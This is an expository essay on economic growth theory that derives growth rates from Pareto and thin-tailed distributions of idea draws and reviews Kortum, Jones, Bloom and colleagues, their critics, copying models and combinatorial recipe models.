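In Howitt's variant, the lowest possible quality of a new idea is always a fixed fraction χ (chi) of the quality already in use, so the whole distribution moves up with every innovation. The chance that a draw beats the frontier is then χ^β, however advanced the frontier is. The average innovation improves on its predecessor by 1/(β − 1), so expected growth is

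(ideas per year) × χ^β / (β − 1)

Suppose β is 2, χ is one half, and researchers have one idea every ten years for each product. One idea in four succeeds, and a successful idea doubles quality on average, so productivity grows by 2.5 percent a year without any growth in research. With twice as many researchers, it would grow by 5 percent a year.

This is the same as Romer's prediction, and it conflicts with the same evidence unless the number of products grows along with the number of researchers, as Young and Peretto assumed. Howitt's variant also requires the lowest quality in the distribution to rise in exact proportion to the frontier. If it rose by only 0.9 percent for every 1 percent rise in the frontier, a draw's chance of success would fall by a factor of 2.5 once the frontier had risen a hundredfold, and growth would slowly fade unless research effort increased.

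Kortum found no unchanging distribution in his setup that would let a constant number of researchers sustain exponential growth. Jones later found one by dropping a technical restriction that Kortum had taken from extreme value theory. In Jones's example, the chance that a draw exceeds x is 1/log x, so one draw in ten exceeds 22,000 and one in a hundred exceeds 10^43. The tail is so fat that as records become rarer, they also become larger by just enough to keep growth going. Jones presents the example as an illustration of his method. If it described the economy, firm sizes would be far more unequal than anyone observes.

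## Why ideas get harder to find, and how the Pareto tail sets the rate

If ideas are Pareto draws, the exponent φ in Jones's growth equation depends only on the tail exponent β. We can then estimate how rare large draws are from how fast research gets harder.

### Deriving the equation from the draws

Suppose the frontier stands at Z. A new draw beats it with probability Z^(−β), and a draw that does so raises the logarithm of the frontier by 1/β on average, at any value of Z. The average gain per draw, counting the failures, is therefore Z^(−β)/β. If each researcher makes one draw a year, then

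growth rate of Z = (1/β) × R × Z^(−β)

Economists call a formula like this an idea production function, because it gives the growth rate of technology in terms of research effort and the current level of technology. This formula is Jones's 1995 equation with β in place of 1 − φ. Romer's case, φ = 1, would require β = 0, which is impossible for any distribution because every draw would then exceed every level of technology.

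The research stock K rises in proportion to Z^β, so replacing K with Z^β in Kortum's growth rate, (1/β) × R/K, also gives the formula above. Doubling the frontier takes a research stock 2^β times as large. With β = 2 and the frontier at 10, one draw in 100 is a record, and one researcher raises the frontier by an average of 0.5 percent a year. With the frontier at 20, only one draw in 400 is a record, and the same researcher raises it by 0.125 percent. Keeping growth the same therefore takes four times as many researchers.

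With a thin-tailed distribution, the exponent rises as the frontier advances. If draws come from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, research gets harder as if β were 5.9 when the frontier is at 5 and about 15 when it is at 14.2. An exponent that keeps rising as a technology matures is therefore a sign that its tail is thinner than Pareto.

The equation also assumes that twice as many researchers make twice as many useful draws. Some of them may try the same thing at the same time. Economists allow for this by replacing R with R^λ, where λ (lambda) is the parallel-research exponent. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make only twice as many useful draws. Long-run growth becomes

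growth rate of Z = (λ/β) × growth rate of R

An economist who assumes λ = 1 and fits the equation to a period of steady growth therefore measures β/λ instead of β. If the estimate is 3 and the true λ is 0.5, the tail exponent β is 1.5. Studies of AI software often report the inverse ratio, λ/β, which they call the returns to research.

### What Bloom and colleagues measured

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues assumed λ = 1 and tested whether β is zero, as Romer's equation implies, both for the whole US economy and for individual technologies. The tests on individual technologies address the claim by Young, Peretto and others that research productivity can stay constant within each product.

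They measured research effort by dividing spending on research and development (R&D) by the wage of skilled workers. If spending grows by 7 percent a year and the wage by 3 percent, research effort grows by about 4 percent. This measure, which they call the effective number of researchers, includes spending on equipment and gives less weight to less able researchers, as long as they earn less. They measured output as the growth of whatever the research was meant to improve, such as the number of transistors on a chip or the yield of a crop.

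In the equation, research productivity falls β times as fast as technology grows. So

β = (annual fall in research productivity) / (annual growth of technology)

Chips are the simplest example of ideas getting harder to find. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, or grew about 35 percent a year. Over the same period, companies such as Intel, Samsung and Texas Instruments raised their research effort 18-fold, or by nearly 7 percent a year. Because growth held steady while research effort rose, research productivity fell by nearly 7 percent a year. The ratio of that decline to the growth rate gives a β of about 7/35, or 0.2.

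For the US economy, research output is measured as TFP growth. Research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while TFP growth has been stable or falling. Research productivity fell by a factor of 41 between the 1930s and the 2000s, halving about every 13 years. The fall is similar or larger when researchers in other rich countries are also counted.

| Field and period | Annual fall in research productivity | β | β if research wages had risen 1 point a year faster | Share of records that at least double the frontier |
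|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930–2015 | 5.1% | 3.1 | 2.5 | 12% |
| Transistors per chip, 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 87% |
| Productivity of the semiconductor industry, 1975–2011 | 5.6% | 0.4 | 0.3 | 76% |
| Agriculture, US research, 1970–2007 | 3.7% | 2.2 | 1.6 | 22% |
| Agriculture, global research, 1980–2010 | 5.5% | 3.3 | 2.7 | 10% |
| Corn yields, seed research only, 1969–2009 | 9.9% | 7.2 | 6.4 | 0.7% |
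| Corn yields, seed and crop-protection research, 1969–2009 | 6.2% | 4.5 | 3.8 | 4% |

The fourth column checks the wage data. If wages had risen faster, the same spending would have bought fewer researchers, so research effort would have grown more slowly. The estimates fall by up to a third but keep the same order. The last column applies the Pareto formula, in which the share is 2^(−β).

For medicine, Bloom and colleagues compared the years of life gained from lower death rates with the number of publications or clinical trials on each disease. Research productivity fell by factors of 1.2 to 25.3, depending on the disease and the measure. These cases have no comparable β because the output is measured in years rather than as a percentage. For firms, they compared growth in sales and similar measures with R&D, and found that research productivity fell by about 8 to 10 percent a year.

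### What the exponents say about ideas

The estimate for the whole economy, 3.1, is close to the 2.8 that Kortum needed to match the growth of private business, so it implies records of about the same size. In corn seed research, where β is 7.2, half of all records would improve on the previous best by less than 10 percent, and doubling the yield would take a research stock about 150 times as large. Jones gives similar values of β for soybeans and an average of about 3 across all the cases.

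The figure for chips is harder to take literally. With β = 0.2, large draws are so common that half of all records would multiply the number of transistors by 32 or more. Three records would then have been enough for the more than millionfold increase since 1971, but chips improved through a long series of much smaller steps.

A better explanation is that a chip combines many technologies whose improvements multiply. If ten separate searches, for example in optics, materials and circuit design, each have a β of 2, and research effort in each grows by 7 percent a year, then each component improves by 3.5 percent a year and the chip by 35 percent. An economist who treats the chip as the product of a single search would measure a β of 0.2, although no single tail is that fat. A low measured β means that progress is fast relative to the growth in research, but it doesn't imply that any one idea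 is likely to be a very large improvement.

The exponent also depends on the unit of output. Halving the width of a transistor fits about four times as many in the same area. If progress in chips came only from shrinking, a β of 0.2 for the number of transistors would be a β of 0.4 for their width. Comparisons between chips and corn therefore depend partly on the units chosen.

### When falling research productivity slows growth

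Growth stays constant as long as research effort rises as fast as research productivity falls, as it did for chips over four decades. Growth slows when research effort rises more slowly.

If research effort on chips had stopped growing, the research stock would have taken about 14 years to double, and growth would have fallen from 35 percent a year to 17.5 percent over that time. Growth would have taken another 29 years to halve again.

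Jones calculates how long growth stays high after a rise in the share of people doing research. He assumes that technology grows by 1 percent a year in the long run and that the rise lifts this to 2 percent. With an exponent of β = 3, half of the extra growth disappears within 14 years. With β = 0.2, this takes 203 years, so a temporary increase in growth could look permanent to people living through it.

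The United States has had a push of this kind. Jones attributes 1 percentage point of annual growth to ideas. In his rough calculation, the labour force grew by 1 percent a year and the share of workers in research grew by 2 percent a year. At β = 3, the larger labour force accounts for only a third of a point. The rest came from the growing research share, which cannot rise forever. By Jones's formula, if the share stopped rising now, growth from ideas would fall from 1 percent to 0.67 percent in 29 years, and towards 0.33 percent in the long run. The calculation leaves out any gain from AI systems or from countries that are only starting to do much research.

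### The dispute over the measures

In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) first object to the unit in which Bloom and colleagues measure ideas. Research productivity in chips fell 18-fold if an idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage, but rose about 64,000-fold if an idea adds a fixed number of transistors, because a modern chip gains far more transistors in a year than an early one had in total. Bloom and colleagues used percentages for chips and crops but years of life for medicine. For one of the medical cases, Guzey and colleagues calculate that research productivity fell 1.9-fold if measured in percentages, but rose 1.2-fold if each extra year of life takes more ideas than the one before.

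In their reply, which appears with the critique, Bloom and colleagues accept that ideas have no natural unit. They chose percentages because living standards have grown exponentially, and they claim that exponential growth is getting harder to sustain. The sampling models avoid part of the problem because they measure research in draws. A draw that beats the frontier does so whether people measure transistors, logarithms of transistors or anything else that rises with them, so records get rarer in any unit. The size of a record and the value of β still depend on the unit. So does the distribution, because the logarithm of a Pareto draw follows an exponential distribution.

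Guzey and colleagues also point out that crop yields, and US TFP since 1950, have risen by roughly constant amounts, not constant percentages. Bloom and colleagues answer that this strengthens their case that ideas are getting harder to find, since exponentially growing research then produces only linear progress. They are right, but this also weakens the case for a Pareto tail. Drawing ideas from an exponential distribution produces exactly this pattern, because the frontier rises with the logarithm of the research stock. A Pareto tail could also produce it if research effort had grown more and more slowly. A few decades of slow growth cannot distinguish these explanations, because a yield that rises by two thirds in 40 years follows nearly the same path either way.

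Their criticism of TFP is harder to dismiss. US TFP fell by about 2 percent between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000 and crop yields rose by 16 percent. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although its income per person had doubled. Jones agrees that Italy did not lose ideas, and attributes such falls to worse allocation of labour and capital.

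Errors in measuring TFP can distort β without reversing the conclusion that ideas are getting harder to find. If ideas had improved technology twice as fast as TFP in every decade, research productivity would still have fallen 41-fold, and β would be half as large. For research productivity to have stayed constant, the growth rate would have had to rise 23-fold along with research effort, for example from 1 percent a year in the 1930s to 23 percent now. Guzey and colleagues cite free services such as online search and Wikipedia as missing output, but these would have to be worth an enormous amount to close that gap.

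Guzey and colleagues try to explain away the 18-fold rise in research effort on chips. Only about a tenth of Intel's patents in the 2010s concerned semiconductors, and Bloom and colleagues' own narrower count, which leaves out other research, gives an 8-fold rise. Guzey and colleagues then assume that half of the remaining research was unrelated to fitting more transistors on a chip, that the average researcher became a quarter as productive as talent moved to software, and that ageing companies made research twice as hard. Together, these assumptions would turn the 8-fold rise into a fall by half.

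They present this as an exercise and say that constant research effort is implausible. Data support the first step, which lowers β for chips from 0.2 to about 0.14. The talent assumption rests on a study of mathematically gifted teenagers, and a fall in talent should already show up as lower pay. Guzey and colleagues reply that pay varies much less than ability. They cite Steve Wozniak, who earned $25,000 at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, when men with a four-year degree earned about $20,500 on average.

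Finally, they argue that a fall in research productivity within one technology doesn't show that ideas in general are harder to find, because new fields keep opening. Bloom and colleagues make the same point and base the general claim on aggregate data. In a sampling model, each new field is a fresh distribution with a low frontier, like a new cross of sugarcane in Barbados.

### Patents per research dollar

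Both sides of that exchange relate research spending directly to productivity. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), the study that Marginal Revolution reported, uses patents to measure the ideas in between. It links patents to the records of all private US employers outside agriculture from 1977 to 2021 to test separately whether research still produces ideas and whether ideas still produce growth.

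Among all firms with R&D data, inflation-adjusted R&D spending nearly tripled, and patents per dollar rose by about half. Among publicly listed companies, patents per dollar ended below where they started. Studies that use only listed companies miss a growing part of invention, because those companies' share of US patents fell from 63 to 55 percent. Manufacturers' share fell from above 70 percent to 30 percent.

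A second test follows the same firms over time. In the late 1970s, a firm that spent 10 percent more on research got about 2.5 percent more patents, and by the 2010s such a firm got nearly 5 percent more. This association may partly reflect good years, when firms both spend and invent more, but good years could explain the trend only if their effect had grown steadily.

Fort and colleagues then looked for a general decline in patenting after accounting for each firm's research, and found a significant one in only two of 18 comparisons. One of the two uses the most familiar pair of measures, patents granted and R&D spending, so the evidence is mixed.

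Firms whose patent stock grew faster also raised their sales per worker faster, and this relationship did not weaken. But the growth common to all firms, whatever they patented, declined, especially after 2002. The Economic Innovation Group, which employs Goldschlag, suggests several possible causes in *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, including slower spread of ideas from leading firms to others, slower growth of the labour supply, and regulation that protects established companies. The study did not test these explanations.

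The patent result is a problem for Kortum's version of the sampling model, in which patents per researcher fall as the research stock grows. They could rise only if the number of products grew faster than the stock. Patenting has moved from manufacturing into software, information and professional services, as one would expect if new searches were opening. Breakthrough patents also surged around the personal computer and the internet in the 1990s and then declined, which fits the same explanation. Fort and colleagues compare this pattern to Evenson and Kislev's account of basic research opening a new field.

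The prediction for patents per researcher also depends on what a patent represents. If each one improves technology by a typical percentage, as in Kortum's model, patents per researcher fall for any β above zero. If each one adds a fixed amount to the level of technology, patents per researcher move with A^(1 − β), and they rise whenever β is below 1. With a β of 3, they fall in both cases, so a rise would require new fields or easier patenting. Changes in patent law could account for part of the rise. Fort and colleagues allow for these changes in their firm-level estimates, but the raw ratio of patents to dollars still includes their effect. They also note that ideas that firms don't patent may have become scarcer.

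Their explanation works best for the aggregate economy and for firms' sales, where weak competition or slow diffusion could hide the effects of good ideas. It works less well for transistors and corn, where Bloom and colleagues measured the technology itself. Poor diffusion among firms does not explain why the best chips needed 18 times as much research for each doubling.

### One ratio, several causes

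Fort and colleagues also object to how Bloom and colleagues obtain β. Bloom and colleagues assume that only the level of technology changes research productivity, so they attribute the whole fall to β. With this method, one can fit any fall by choosing the right β for the sector and period. A sampling model can allow β to differ between sectors, since corn and chips can have different tails, but it has difficulty with a β that changes between periods in the same sector, because a Pareto tail has one exponent.

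Several other processes could produce the same fall. Benjamin Jones (2009) found that as knowledge accumulated, inventors made their first invention later in life and worked in larger teams. If researchers need longer to reach the frontier, each makes fewer draws in a career. Ekerdt and Wu (2024) attribute falling research productivity to a growing share of workers choosing research, which lowers the average researcher's ability. In their account, the fall would end when that share stopped rising.

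Duplicated effort and knowledge spillovers also affect the estimate. When research grows at a steady rate, the exponent that an economist measures with λ = 1 is

β / (λ × (1 + γ))

where γ is the strength of the spillover, as in Kortum's model with improving distributions. If λ is 0.5 and γ is 1, the two effects cancel, and the measured value is also the tail exponent.

Two kinds of evidence could separate the tail exponent from λ, the exponent on research effort R. Within a single search, the size of records depends only on the tail exponent, however many draws researchers duplicate. A sudden change in research effort would reveal λ, because the frontier and the research stock barely move in the first months, so growth changes only through R^λ.

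When research grows steadily, predicted steady growth depends only on the ratio of β to λ. Their separate values matter when research effort jumps. With a measured exponent (β/λ) of 3, a tenfold increase in effort makes growth ten times as fast at first if λ is 1 and β is 3, but only 3.2 times as fast if λ is 0.5 and β is 1.5.

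## Where a Pareto distribution of ideas could come from, and what else it implies

The estimates of β in the previous section assume a Pareto tail. Kortum showed that steady growth requires one if a steadily growing number of researchers samples an unchanging distribution, but he didn't explain why ideas should be distributed that way. Xavier Gabaix and other economists have explained other Pareto distributions, such as those of city sizes, firm sizes and incomes, but their explanations usually start from exponential growth, which Kortum derives from a Pareto distribution. Jones calls this a "chicken and egg" problem.

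### How growth produces Pareto distributions

The simplest version needs only growth and differences in age. Lecture slides from Queen's University (2015) apply it to incomes. Suppose everyone starts work with an income of 1, incomes grow by 2 percent a year, and 4 percent of workers leave each year and are replaced by beginners. Then half of all workers have worked for more than 17 years and earn more than 1.41, and a quarter have worked for more than 35 years and earn more than 2. The share earning more than x is x^(−2), so incomes follow a Pareto distribution whose exponent is the exit rate divided by the growth rate.

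Gabaix's 1999 explanation of city sizes relies on luck instead of age. All cities grow at a common rate, but each also has random ups and downs proportional to its size. For example, a city's size relative to the common trend might double each decade with probability 1/3 and halve with probability 2/3, but never fall below 1. In the long run, as many cities move up from each size to the next as move back down, so each size has half as many cities as the size below it. Half of all cities then have size 2 or more, a quarter have size 4 or more, and an eighth have size 8 or more. This is a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1, a pattern known as Zipf's law.

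Without the lower barrier, city sizes keep spreading out and approach a lognormal distribution, whose tail is thinner than any Pareto tail.

Jones (2004), in *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change*, calls Gabaix's result and Kortum's "two sides of the same coin", but Gabaix's distribution covers cities that exist at one moment, while Kortum's covers techniques that nobody has found yet. Undiscovered techniques have no sizes that grow or shrink over time, so Gabaix's mechanism can't give them a fat tail. It could only matter for idea draws if people drew new techniques from those already in use.

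### Copying techniques already in use

Lucas and Moll (2014), in *Knowledge Growth and the Allocation of Time*, model an economy in which people copy better techniques from each other but never invent new ones. Each person knows one technique and divides their time between producing with it and searching for a better one. Searchers meet people picked at random from the whole economy and copy the other person's technique if it is better than their own.

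Let S be the share of people whose productivity is above some level, and let a be the number of meetings each searcher has per year. To keep things simple, suppose that everyone searches equally hard. Each of the 1 − S people below the level has a chance of a × S per year of meeting someone above it, so

yearly increase in S = a × S × (1 − S)

At high levels of productivity S is tiny, 1 − S is close to 1, and S grows at the rate a. If a is 4 percent, the share of people above every high level rises by 4 percent a year. In a Pareto distribution with β = 2, this is the same as raising everyone's productivity by 2 percent, because 1.02 squared is about 1.04. The tail keeps its shape and moves up at a constant rate,

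growth rate of productivity = a / β

The formula is the same as Kortum's, with the meeting rate in place of the growth rate of the research stock. Unlike in Kortum's model, growth can continue forever with a constant meeting rate and no increase in population or effort, because the people one might meet keep getting better.

Growth then depends on the tail of the initial distribution. If productivity starts exponentially distributed, a 4 percent increase in S moves the tail up by a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, and growth fades. If the initial distribution has a ceiling, growth ends when everyone has reached it. A fatter initial tail raises growth directly and also makes searching more rewarding, so people search more.

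Lucas and Moll accept that their assumption, taken literally, means "all knowledge already exists at time 0". With a finite population, somebody must have the best technique, and growth stops once everyone has copied it. But a finite economy could follow the model for centuries before then. With 8 billion people, β = 2 and a meeting rate of 4 percent, it would take about 570 years for half the population to reach the best technique.

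The model's fit to actual growth is less impressive because Lucas and Moll choose the meeting rate to produce growth of 2 percent a year. They take β = 2 from the spread of American earnings, which implies an average of one meeting every 25 years. Firm sizes suggest β = 1, which would imply one meeting every 50 years.

*Equilibrium Imitation and Growth* (Perla and Tonetti, 2014) models firms instead of people. Each firm either produces or pays a cost to copy a technique from a randomly chosen producing firm, and only firms with productivity below a threshold choose to copy. The distribution stays Pareto because cutting off its lower end leaves another Pareto distribution with the same exponent. With β = 2, raising the lowest productivity from 1 to 1.02 cuts off just under 4 percent of firms, which then draw new techniques from the distribution that remains. Repeating this every year gives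 growth of 2 percent a year.

### Adding undiscovered techniques

Copying alone raises average productivity but can't improve the best technique in the economy. Lucas and Moll therefore add a second source of ideas, a fixed distribution from which people occasionally discover techniques for themselves. If both distributions have Pareto tails, the one with the fatter tail determines long-run growth, which equals *a* divided by the lower of the two exponents.

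The frequency of discoveries doesn't affect the long-run growth rate, as long as it is above zero. A discovery puts one person at a new level, and copying multiplies the number of people there. If discoveries with β = 2 became a hundred times rarer, productivity would eventually be a tenth as high as it would have been otherwise, but it would grow just as fast. Without copying, the model becomes a search by a fixed number of researchers, and growth fades. Lucas and Moll conclude that the spread of ideas drives growth in their model more than the discovery of new ones does.

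This still requires a Pareto assumption, because growth dies out if neither the distribution of initial techniques nor the distribution of undiscovered ones has a Pareto tail. In reality the initial techniques must be limited, so the undiscovered ones need the Pareto tail, which is Kortum's original assumption.

Luttmer (2012), in *Eventually, Noise and Imitation Implies Balanced Growth*, does derive both the growth and the tail. His economy can start from a productivity distribution with a ceiling. Firms copy each other, and each firm's productivity also changes at random by some percentage. In a simple version,

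growth rate = s × √(2a)

where s is the standard deviation of the yearly random change. If s is 7 percent and a is 4 percent, productivity grows by 2 percent a year, and the distribution develops an approximately Pareto tail with an exponent of about 4. The random changes keep pushing some firms ahead, and copying pulls the others after them.

Luttmer's model gets both results by assuming that, however far technology has progressed, a 7 percent gain is as likely for the most advanced firm as for any other and takes no extra research. But Bloom and colleagues found that such gains require more and more research in chips, crops and medicine.

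### Copying only from better firms

In the models with random meetings, the most productive firms rarely find anything worth copying, so they grow more slowly than the rest. This conflicts with Gibrat's law, the rough empirical regularity that a firm's average growth rate doesn't depend on its size. *Economic Growth and the Rise of Large Firms* (Chen 2026) makes its model consistent with the law by having each firm meet only firms more productive than itself.

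With a Pareto distribution, a meeting then adds an average of 1/β to the logarithm of a firm's productivity, however productive the firm already is. The distribution remains Pareto, but its exponent falls over time because the leading firms no longer wait for the others to catch up. In Chen's full model, the exponent falls towards 1, the value in Zipf's law, and long-run growth no longer depends on the initial exponent.

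Chen finds some support for this in data on firm sizes. Across 33 OECD countries between 2008 and 2017, a doubling of income per person was associated with a fall of about 0.05 in the exponent. Chen also cites a study in which the exponent for the largest 1 percent of American firms fell from 1.17 in 1995 to 0.99 in 2014. The model also predicts that output per person is proportional to β/(β − 1), and American growth since 1978 has followed this closely. But when the exponent is near 1, small errors in estimating it change the prediction a lot. A fall from 1.10 to 1.05 nearly doubles predicted output.

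Whether firms can copy others far ahead of them also matters when meetings are random. In one variant of Lucas and Moll's model, the chance of successful copying falls as the gap widens, but never below some minimum, and long-run growth is proportional to that minimum. Chen cites a survey of technology adoption in which firms rarely adopted technologies far ahead of their own, and larger firms were more likely to adopt the most advanced ones.

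Chen's equation for the distribution also applies to starting points that aren't Pareto. If productivity is exponentially distributed and every firm meets more productive ones at a constant rate, the distribution stays exponential. Each meeting raises a firm's productivity, on average, by the current mean, so mean productivity grows exponentially at the meeting rate. Whether copying needs a Pareto tail to sustain growth therefore depends on which firms can learn from which, and that is hard to observe.

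### Why output depends on capital and labour as it does

The Cobb-Douglas production function is the standard equation for output, with capital raised to the power α and labour to the power 1 − α. It implies that 1 percent more capital raises output by α percent, however much capital there already is. Economists usually assume this function because it is simple and because capital's share of income has been fairly stable in some countries, but Jones (2004) derives it from ideas drawn from a Pareto distribution.

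In Jones's model, each idea is a technique described by two numbers, its output per unit of labour and its output per unit of capital. A technique uses labour and capital in fixed proportions, so extra machines add no output without workers to run them. The two numbers are drawn independently from Pareto distributions, with exponents βL for labour and βC for capital.

A technique produces more than y only if there is enough capital and enough labour. If the lowest possible draw is 1 for both, the chance of this, for high enough y, is

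(y / capital)^(−βC) × (y / labour)^(−βL)

This makes the output of a randomly drawn technique Pareto as well, with exponent βC + βL. The best of K techniques therefore produces about

(K × capital^βC × labour^βL)^(1 / (βC + βL))

apart from luck. This is a Cobb-Douglas function in which α equals βC/(βC + βL).

Jones uses βL = 5 and βC = 2.5, which makes α one third. If a firm doubles its capital, its output barely rises with its current technique, but 5.7 times as many of the known techniques can now reach any given high output. By switching to the best of them, the firm can raise its output by 26 percent, the same gain it would get from drawing 5.7 times as many ideas. In a simulation that allows some substitution within each technique, Jones estimated α at 0.325, close to the predicted one third.

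The same assumption explains why technical progress seems to make workers more productive but not machines. When the economy invests a constant share of output, capital and output grow at the same rate in the long run. With fixed proportions and no idle machines, output per unit of capital equals the capital productivity of the technique in use, so capital productivity has no trend. Better capital-saving techniques keep appearing, but firms don't choose them because capital is becoming plentiful while labour isn't. All the gains come through labour productivity, and output per worker grows at the growth rate of K divided by βL. Economists call this labour-augmenting technical change, and standard growth models need it for steady growth unless the production function is Cobb-Douglas.

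These results make it possible to split the exponent β, which Bloom and colleagues estimated at 3.1 for total factor productivity in the US economy. That estimate corresponds to βC + βL in Jones's model. If capital's share is one third, βL is about 2.1 and βC about 1.

The economist Hendrik Houthakker had already derived a Cobb-Douglas function from a Pareto distribution in 1955. In his model, each firm uses inputs in fixed proportions, which follow a Pareto distribution across firms, and can produce only a limited amount. The function describes the firms' total output. Producing more means bringing in less efficient firms, so doubling both inputs less than doubles output. In Jones's model, ideas are nonrival, so the economy can use its best idea for every unit it produces, and doubling both inputs doubles output.

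### How much support this gives the assumption

A realistic production function is not strong evidence for Pareto ideas, because Jones also gets both results from a simpler model without random draws. In that model, firms choose from a menu of techniques on which each 1 percent gain in labour productivity lowers capital productivity by the same fixed percentage. Pareto draws produce such a menu, but any other process that produced one would give the same results. Some evidence also fits the theory poorly. Jones notes that capital's share has moved substantially in many countries and industries, and that many economists interpret the falling price of equipment as progress in capital, which his model rules out in the long run.

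More direct evidence comes from the value of inventions. In studies that Jones reviews, the values of patents worth more than $500,000 follow a Pareto distribution, although a lognormal fits the full range of values better. If the tail were lognormal, growth would eventually fade. The number of papers per scientist also follows a Pareto distribution, and the number of patents per inventor may too.

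The exponents from these studies are typically between 0.5 and 1.5, well below the value of about 3 that growth data imply. With β = 1, half of all records would at least double productivity, which Jones considers too large for the whole economy.

Money values are also a poor measure of productivity. In Kortum's model, every product has the same sales, and a patent's yearly profit can't exceed those sales, so a few extremely valuable patents would have to reflect something other than productivity, such as large differences in market size. Gabaix's mechanism could give market and firm sizes a Pareto distribution even if ideas didn't have one. In his later work, Jones finds it "slightly uncomfortable" to assume a Pareto distribution in order to get growth, and instead lets researchers combine ideas with thin-tailed productivities.

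## Exponential growth without a Pareto tail: combining ideas

In the simplest version of Kortum's model, researchers draw each idea without building on earlier ones. Inventors usually combine existing ideas. Gutenberg's printing press, for example, combined movable type, paper, ink, advances in metallurgy and a wine press. The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of things to combine, so combining ideas might supply enough draws to sustain growth even from a thin-tailed distribution.

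### Weitzman's limit on processing ideas

In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) used plant breeding as a model for research, as Evenson and Kislev had. In the model, researchers cross two existing ideas the way breeders cross two varieties. A successful hybrid joins the stock of ideas, and researchers can then cross it with all the others.

The stock of ideas grows slowly at first and then explodes. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on models of this kind, starts with 100 ideas, which form 4,950 pairs. If 1 percent of the pairs work, researchers gain 49 ideas. The resulting 149 ideas form 6,076 untried pairs, which yield about 60 more ideas. The sixth round has 1.6 million new pairs, and the seventh has 153 million.

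Testing pairs takes resources, and these eventually set the limit. If each test costs $1 million, the entire output of the United States in 2020, $21 trillion, would pay for 21 million tests. That is enough for the sixth round but not for the seventh. Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, write Weitzman's rule as

new ideas per year = H × π(S / H)

where H is the number of untried combinations, S is research spending, and π(S/H) is the chance that a combination works, given how much researchers spend on each. When H is very large, they can spend only a tiny amount on each combination. The chance of success is then roughly proportional to that amount, so π(S/H) is about c × S/H for some constant c. H cancels out, leaving

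new ideas per year = c × S

From that point on, extra combinations make no difference. New ideas raise output, a fixed share of output pays for research, and the economy grows at a constant rate that depends on how much people save and how much they spend on research.

This explains steady growth without a Pareto distribution, but it shares a weakness with Romer's model. In the long run, research spending and wages grow at the same rate, so the spending pays for a constant number of researchers, who produce a constant growth rate. Research productivity never falls, which contradicts the decline that Bloom and colleagues measured.

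The result also requires the success rate of combinations to stay the same for a given amount of spending. In the other cases Weitzman considered, growth can stop if ideas become harder to combine, or become infinite if they become easier to combine. His model also counts useful ideas without ranking them. As the essay points out, the light bulb was valuable mainly because it was better than the candle, not because it gave people a second source of light.

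### Recipes made from N ingredients

In *Endogenous Production Networks* (Acemoglu and Azar, 2020), firms can make a product from labour and any subset of the other products, and each subset has its own productivity. With N other products there are 2^N subsets, since each product is either in or out. Acemoglu and Azar focus on the case in which one new product appears each period, so the number of subsets doubles every period. The number of draws then grows exponentially, as in Kortum's model, so they still need a Pareto tail for exponential growth in productivity.

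Their model inspired Jones to let N, the number of ingredients, grow exponentially. He treats an idea as a recipe made from some of these ingredients, and the productivity of each recipe as an independent draw from a fixed distribution. Ten ingredients make 1,024 recipes, twenty make about a million, and 266 make roughly as many as there are atoms in the observable universe. When Romer presented calculations like these at a seminar, the economist George Akerlof reportedly asked whether most of the combinations weren't "like chicken ice cream". In Jones's model most combinations can be bad, because the economy uses only the best recipe for each product.

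The number of draws K is now 2^N. For exponential draws with a mean of 1, the frontier was log K − log ε, where ε is a random number with a mean of 1. Since log 2 is 0.69, substituting 2^N for K gives

Z = 0.69 × N − log ε

The random term doesn't grow, so in the long run the frontier grows at the same rate as N. If N grows by 4 percent a year, it goes from 100 to 200 in about 17 years, and the frontier goes from about 69 to about 139. If K grew by 4 percent a year instead, as in Kortum's model, the frontier would rise by only 0.7 in that time.

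Researchers add the ingredients and learn how good the new recipes are. Jones assumes that

yearly increase in N = δ × R^λ × N^φ, with φ below 1

where δ is a constant, R is research effort and λ is the parallel-research exponent. In this equation, φ measures how much existing ingredients help or, if it is negative, hinder the work of adding new ones. In the long run N grows λ/(1 − φ) times as fast as research effort, so growth still depends on a growing population of researchers.

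The derivation extends to the Weibull distribution, in which the chance that a draw exceeds x is e^(−x^b). The shape parameter b, for which Jones also uses the letter β, sets how thin the tail is. If b is 1, the distribution is exponential, and a higher b makes the tail thinner. When x has this distribution, x^b has an exponential distribution, so Z^b is about 0.69 × N and

growth rate of Z = (growth rate of N) / b

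The tail of the normal distribution behaves like that of a Weibull distribution with b = 2. So if N grows by 4 percent a year, the best of 2^N normal draws grows by 2 percent a year.

The result depends on researchers being able to combine any number of ingredients. If they could combine only two at a time, 100 ingredients would give 4,950 recipes. With N growing by 4 percent a year, the number of recipes would grow by only about 8 percent a year, and growth from thin-tailed draws would fade. Across all 2^N recipes, the average one uses half of the ingredients.

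### Which distributions give steady growth

The chance that a draw exceeds the frontier, P(Z), is about 1/K, so −log P(Z) is about log K and grows at the same rate as N. For the frontier to grow steadily at half that rate, −log P(Z) has to quadruple each time Z doubles, so it must be proportional to Z². More generally, steady exponential growth requires −log P(x) to behave like x^a at high x, for some positive a, and the frontier then grows at the growth rate of N divided by a.

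Jones proves this in terms of an elasticity, the percentage by which P(x) falls when x rises by 1 percent. For a Pareto distribution, the elasticity is a constant, β. Combinatorial growth in the number of draws makes the frontier grow steadily if and only if the elasticity rises as a power of x, as it does for the normal, exponential, Weibull, gamma and logistic distributions.

Some other familiar distributions don't. The table shows how much the logarithm of the frontier rises in a year when N grows by 4 percent. A rise of 0.02 means growth of about 2 percent.

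| Distribution of draws | N = 100 | N = 400 | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, β = 2 | 1.4 | 5.5 | explodes |
| Lognormal | 0.24 | 0.47 | explodes |
| Exponential | 0.04 | 0.04 | steady |
| Normal | 0.02 | 0.02 | steady |
| Gompertz | 0.009 | 0.007 | fades |

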